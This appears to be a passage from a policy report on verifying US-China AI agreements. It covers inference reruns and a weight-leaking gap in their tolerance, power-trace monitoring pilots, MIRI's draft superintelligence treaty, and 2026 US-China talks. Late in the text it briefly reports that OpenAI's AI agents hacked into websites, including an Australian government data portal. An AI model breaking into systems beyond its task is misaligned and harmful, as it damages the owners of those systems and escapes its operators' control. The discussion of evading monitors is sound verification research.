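Even when the operator is honest, running the same model twice on the same request can give different answers, because computers round numbers. A chip that keeps only three digits would add 0.4 to 100, get 100.4 and round this to 100. If it added another 0.4, it would still have 100. But if it first added 0.4 and 0.4 to get 0.8, and then added 100, it would get 100.8 and round this to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they add up thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests they process at once. The differences are tiny, but one of them can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and everything it writes after that may change.

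The cluster can allow for this by accepting answers that are close enough, but the tolerance leaves some information in each answer that the check can't account for. Cankaya and colleagues estimate it at about 0.1 bits per token, a token being a word or part of a word. If 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the worst case is 40 million bits a second, at which a one-terabyte model could leave the site in less than three days. They consider this by far the largest remaining weakness in what the gateway can control.

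The better solution is to make reruns exact. Cankaya argues that the host only has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment. The cluster can then repeat the additions in the original order, even on different hardware. He has demonstrated this on a small model with four billion weights, using software he had not yet tuned for speed. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that makes a large commercial model's results repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed. Exact reruns therefore look achievable, but nobody has shown what resources they would require across a whole data centre run by an unwilling host.

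Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed cluster, because they could let the host show that the approved model produced an answer while keeping the model's weights secret. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that a full proof takes about 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. That is too slow for checking every answer but more practical for a sample, since 33 machines could produce 3,200 proofs in about a day. However, the most advanced models are much larger, and the proofs use whole-number arithmetic, which doesn't yet reproduce a chip's rounding.

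Anchuri and colleagues propose a quicker method that spot-checks random paths through the computation and takes the host milliseconds. In their tests it reliably detected when the host had substituted a model that behaved very differently, but it gives weaker assurance than a full proof. It also reveals some information about the model, so a host that wants to keep its weights secret could not use it in its present form.

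### The pilots of 2026

Engineers have begun to test parts of these systems on real hardware. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot uses DiFR, a method that allows for small rounding differences. Amodo's account of the project gives no results.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power cable of a single H200 chip hosted by Amodo and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a statistical model only to recordings of permitted work, then used it to flag anything that looked different. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second intervals that contained forbidden training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

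This is a good result, but it covers only one chip running one small AI model. It also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work, which the monitor has to make on the host's own hardware. If 100,000 chips each had a probe that performed equally well, the monitor would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour and would need a stricter rule for deciding which to investigate.

The start-up Lucid Computing is preparing a broader test. According to its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the company is fitting equipment to two servers, each with eight H100 chips, inside a government-funded research institute. The equipment should show where the chips are, whether their activity matches the declared jobs, and which model they have loaded. To identify the model, it relies on the chips' own signed statements, which a rival state would be slow to believe.

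The institute's specialists will attack the system. They write the test plan without showing it to Lucid before the tests, and both sides have agreed to publish failures as well as successes. The targets include estimating computation from power readings to within 10% and detecting any unauthorised move of the chips. The project is due to run for 18 months and has not reported results. Lucid describes the system as "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and says nobody has worked out how to expand it from two servers to 100,000 chips. The company also offers researchers free use of a test area in a data centre in Sunnyvale, California. According to its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, the test area had one cabinet installed and the company could not promise any AI chips.

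The field most lacks independent attempts to break its monitoring systems. Lucid cites a progress review in which Amodo judged that three areas of work were not on track: securing the rerun computers, physical security, and proving that taps are correctly installed. Nobody had started attacking a rerun system to look for weaknesses.

Both pilots have a cooperative host, as the exercises between Britain and Norway did. They can show whether the equipment works and whether skilled attackers can defeat it, but not whether a government would let a rival install it beside its most valuable models. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed these methods at a workshop on 17 May 2026. But after the earlier meeting in Berkeley, Cankaya reported that almost nobody in mainland China was working on verification for AI treaties. Specialists in one of the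 countries most likely to have to host the equipment have therefore given the designs little scrutiny.

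## Draft AI treaties: hidden chips, custody and the time left after a refusal

Network taps and reruns can check only the data centres that a host has declared. A treaty would also have to deal with chips the host did not declare, and with a host that expels the monitors and keeps its chips running. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft of fifteen articles, with commentary, that is meant to cover both problems.

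Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) until researchers know how to control it. MIRI thinks a superintelligence built with present methods would most likely kill everyone. Many other researchers put that risk much lower. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

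### What the draft would limit

The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and Article IV bans any run of more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors "physically present at the training facility", and the host has to let officials examine the code and data. Smaller runs need no approval. Models that existed before the treaty may receive up to 10²³ operations of further training.

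This is a strict limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3, a model it released in December 2024. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. A limit on operations also loosens with time, because better algorithms have cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. Such research is much harder to monitor, since a few people with ordinary computers could do some of it in secret.

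Article V requires the host to put every cluster of more than 16 "H100-equivalents" in a declared, monitored site. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners. Smaller clusters might have to move into shared sites, where their owners could still use them remotely.

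Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, the host would submit a register of its chips, listing their location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials certified their destruction. This rule would prevent the problem Iraq created for itself in 1991 when it destroyed weapons with no inspector present.

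An appendix schedules monitoring by cluster size. It would begin on the first day at clusters of more than 10,000 chips, by day 10 at those above 1,000 and by day 100 at those above 100. The smallest would take two years, although Article V allows only 120 days for all clusters. Starting with the largest makes sense because they could break the training limit soonest, but it also gives a host about three months to split a 900-chip cluster into pieces too small to count. The draft forbids this, but the ban can't be enforced unless someone detects the split.

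### Inspections that either power could veto

The treaty's Executive Council would at first have two members, the United States and China. Under Article X, an inspection of a suspected undeclared site "requires approval by consensus of the Executive Council", so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. If it allowed the inspection, it would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. It could still reject individual inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

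Twenty visits are enough only if intelligence has narrowed the search. If one hidden site is among 500 suspicious buildings, 20 random visits have a 4% chance of finding it. The chance rises to 50% if intelligence cuts the list to 40 buildings.

The commentary cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model, but under that treaty a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let a 15-member council approve inspections by majority vote, so a host could not block one alone. Scher and colleagues start with the smaller council because any AI agreement needs the two leading powers. That is realistic, but it makes the right to inspect weakest against the two countries most able to build a superintelligence.

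The draft is tougher at declared sites. Article VII provides for continuous monitoring, and if inspectors cannot tell what a cluster is doing, the host has to switch it off. But it also permits reduced physical access at sensitive sites such as military data centres, which would be an obvious place for a cheating host to put forbidden work.

A technical body would coordinate the monitoring and pass everything it learned to both governments, which would also run their own intelligence operations. In Iraq, the United States reportedly hid some of its spying inside a UN commission. Under this arrangement, the rivals would inspect each other openly, but they would lose most of the benefit of a neutral intermediary, because whatever inspectors reported from a Chinese data centre would reach Washington.

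### Looking for undeclared chips

A search would start with the manufacturers. Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. A monitor could add up what the chip companies had sold and subtract what hosts had registered, much as UNSCOM accounted for Iraq's imported missiles.

Suppose one country received a million H100s and its register lists 970,000. The missing 30,000 might be broken, resold abroad or running in a secret data centre. If they were all in one data centre, they could complete a banned training run in about 23 hours, so a register that is 97% complete is not complete enough.

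The real gap could be larger. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. Those estimates differ by 900,000 chips, and 1% of that number at one secret site could finish a banned training run in about three days. China also makes its own AI chips, and the records of those are in China.

Other methods involve looking for the buildings or the people who work in them. Scher and colleagues rate each method by the size of cluster it could help find. The last column adds whether the host could block the method.

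| Method | Smallest cluster it might reveal | Host's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 10,000 chips, perhaps 1,000 | Not needed |
| Power use | 10,000 chips | Needed for electricity records, but not to see power lines from space |
| Production and sales records | 16 chips, if the records are complete | Needed for companies on the host's territory |
| Whistleblowers | 16 chips | Not needed, but the host can punish them |
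| Interviews with technicians | 16 chips, but less reliably | Needed |
| Inspections | 100 chips, perhaps 16 | Needed |

Without the host's cooperation, a monitor can expect to find most sites of 10,000 chips or more. For much smaller sites, it has to rely on foreign sales records and informers. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts before cooling, but a thousand draw only 0.7 megawatts, which would not stand out at a factory. A host might also hide a large cluster in an aluminium smelter, which already has heavy power lines. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter, but that would again require the host's consent.

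Article X would require governments to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also recommends protecting whistleblowers, and warns that developers' self-reports do not replace outside oversight. A government is unlikely to protect an employee who exposes its own secret project, so asylum abroad would help more than the ban on retaliation.

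### How long a breach would take

An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common number format. A well-run training job might use 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. If a host has N such chips working together, it reaches the limit after

10²⁴ / (N × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds.

| Chips | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
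| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9½ months |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues assume a less precise number format that lets each chip do about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so their times are 2.5 times shorter.

Crossing the limit would break the treaty but would not by itself produce a superintelligence, since dozens of models had already used more than 10²⁴ operations by 2025. Nobody knows how many operations building a superintelligence would take, so the last column of the table uses a thousand times the limit as an illustration. At that figure, a host with 100,000 chips would need more than nine months, which leaves time for talks and sanctions. But if algorithms kept improving threefold each year, the same job would take about 11 days three years later.

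The draft's dispute procedure is too slow to stop the faster banned runs. Article XI gives a government five days to explain itself, and a host has another 24 hours to open a site once the council calls for an inspection. In those six days, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could complete two banned runs. Inspectors stationed at a declared site would know at once if the host threw them out, but even a short delay could give the host time to finish a run. In 1996, Iraq kept inspectors waiting outside some sites for up to 17 hours, long enough for 100,000 chips to finish two runs.

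Sanctions usually take weeks or months to have an effect, so only sabotage or a military strike could stop a three-day training run, and only if somebody had prepared it beforehand. A treaty like this might interrupt a long project, but it could not reliably prevent a single run just above the limit.

The calculation also leaves out models that the host has already trained. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that once AI could automate much of AI research, a treaty would also have to control the use of trained models, which would be more intrusive. According to Amodo, AI developers were already thinking of such automation when they asked for pacing tools in July 2026. If trained models can do the dangerous research, a host that expels its monitors could begin it without training anything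 first.

### Moving, disabling or guarding the chips

Joint guards would make a seizure obvious, but they could not hold off the host's army. To gain much time, the guards would need a way to make the chips useless before soldiers arrived. Scher and colleagues mention "mutual killswitches", with which the United States and China could each permanently shut down the other's clusters. The host would then have to replace the chips, which could take months or years. But a rival government, or any hacker who found the switch, could also shut down computers that the host's banks and hospitals may depend on. Chip controls secure enough for such a rivalry don't exist yet, and the commentary cites an estimate that they would take two to five years to develop.

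Another suggestion is to build a licence into new chips, so that they stop working unless several governments renew it. If each licence lasted 30 days, a host that withdrew just after a renewal could use its chips for a month, long enough for 10,000 chips to complete about ten runs at the limit. A shorter licence would allow fewer. Like the instalments of reactor fuel sent to Ukraine, the renewals would give the host a continuing reason to comply. But the licences would not affect chips already in use.

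The commentary mentions third-party custody in one sentence, which suggests that key AI equipment could be moved to other countries and confiscated or destroyed if its owner left the treaty. Apart from the neutral data centres that Harack and colleagues suggest, there are few proposals for holding chips abroad.

Chips would in some ways make a better deposit than uranium. A custodian can count them by serial number, and the owner gives up less by handing them over because it can keep using them remotely. But chips go out of date within a few years, and a country with its own factories could make more, as Iran enriched more uranium after its shipment to Russia. Article VI would help by letting the council cap chip production. It would still be hard to find a custodian that neither the United States nor China could pressure, and the owner's data would be in a foreign country.

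The articles themselves require a handover only when a country leaves. Under Article XV, the country must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, either hand over its large clusters to council-approved control or permanently disable them. A government leaving in order to use its chips would be the least likely to comply. North Korea cut the IAEA's seals before it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

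Smaller sites would also slow a breach. A site limited to 1,000 chips would need 29 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, but inspectors would then have to watch 100 sites in a country with 100,000 chips. The draft instead concentrates chips in fewer places, partly so that other countries can disable them more easily.

### Permission to attack

Article XII permits "Protective Actions" against any country, whether or not it has signed, if there is "credible evidence" that it is trying to build a superintelligence. These actions include "cyber operations to sabotage AI development" and "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware". The attacker should try other measures first unless time is short. It must explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat has gone. Members promise not to retaliate against a measured strike or treat it as a provocation.

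Scher and colleagues argue that governments that understood the danger would probably act anyway, and that written conditions make the threat clearer and harder to abuse. The argument has some merit, since the article forbids using a strike as a pretext for taking territory or overthrowing a government.

There are serious objections, however. The attacker judges its own evidence, as the United States did before it invaded Iraq in 2003. The council reviews the strike afterwards, but because it acts by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. The draft also appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not obviously an armed attack. Countries that never signed would not have agreed to any of this. Since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons,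 a promise not to retaliate gives either of them little protection.

Article XII also gives honest hosts a reason to refuse inspection. The register lists the location of every large cluster, and the commentary notes that concentrated chips are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary". A government that signed would give its rival a list of targets. Iran makes a similar complaint about IAEA inspections.

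Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 air strikes on Iraq and the June 2025 strikes on Iran as precedents. Inspectors stayed out of Iraq for almost four years after the 1998 strikes, and the IAEA lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium after those in 2025. Strikes might work better against chips, which are useless in a collapsed building, but a host that expected an attack could move them. An eight-chip server weighs about 130 kilograms, so 10,000 chips would fit into perhaps ten lorries, though the host would need another building with enough power and cooling to run them.

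A government that shared MIRI's view that no one could control a superintelligence would gain nothing by building one in secret. The inspections and threats are meant for governments that think they could control one. Such a government might expect an enormous gain from being first, so even the prospect of air strikes might not deter it.

### Agreements short of a ban

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is more exploratory. Its twelve contributors, who include Chinese and American scholars, published it through the Safe AI Forum on 24 November. They ask how the two countries could turn shared safety goals into specific claims that each can check, and discuss methods based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say these methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing before both sides could accept them. The Chinese participation matters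 because so few specialists in mainland China had worked on the subject.

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing also wants evidence that outsiders can test. Dong favours tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, along with cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about the model's weights or data. These measures would address much of the fear of espionage at declared sites, but they would not help inspectors find a secret data centre that produced no records.

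Wagman argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. She is right that trust isn't necessary, but each side would still need good evidence that the other had applied the brakes. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Sheehan recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest and pragmatic. If each country worked on its own systems, it wouldn't have to admit the other's inspectors, but it couldn't be sure how much the other had done.

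Some analysts doubt that the two governments will accept serious inspection. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that their rivalry leaves any talks vulnerable to concerns about intent, access, verification and security. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Andrew Harding of the conservative Heritage Foundation wants Washington to keep its technological leverage. In *Xi Comes to Washington* (2026), he would judge summits by whether the two sides carry out their commitments, not by how many new agreements they announce.

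Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the British institute GovAI, reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. If no lead ever feels large enough, the US government might refuse to slow down on its own, and might also refuse a treaty that held both countries to the same limit, however well it could check Chinese compliance.

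### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The official talks of 2026 have dealt with much less than a ban. On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), he presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty, and the American side kept export controls on chips out of the talks.

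Four days later President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met at the White House and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular AI dialogue (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). By mid-November the channel was still not operating, and the two governments relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

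The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's state news agency gave a more general account, reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the arrangement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

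Neither country has a practical way to verify the promise about military decisions. Satellite images can't show whether an officer or a program ordered a missile launch, and a software update could remove the human from the process without visible signs. A monitor would need access to the other side's command systems, which neither government is likely to allow. The two sides could also disagree about which operations are "major".

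Each government can partly check the other's use of the incident channel. It will know whether the other answers a call, and it can compare a warning with what it sees on its own networks. It won't know about incidents the other side keeps quiet, so it can check whether the warnings it receives are correct much better than whether it has been told everything. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The American company OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If such agents broke into a Chinese power company, a prompt call might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack, though Beijing would have little evidence beyond Washington's word.

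MIRI's suggested path to a treaty begins with similar steps. After joint declarations and secure channels, the two governments would notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits and test inspections. But Article VI assumes that members may buy AI chips from one another, and on 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in other countries. Washington is not offering access to chips, which is one of the main rewards Beijing could expect for admitting inspectors.
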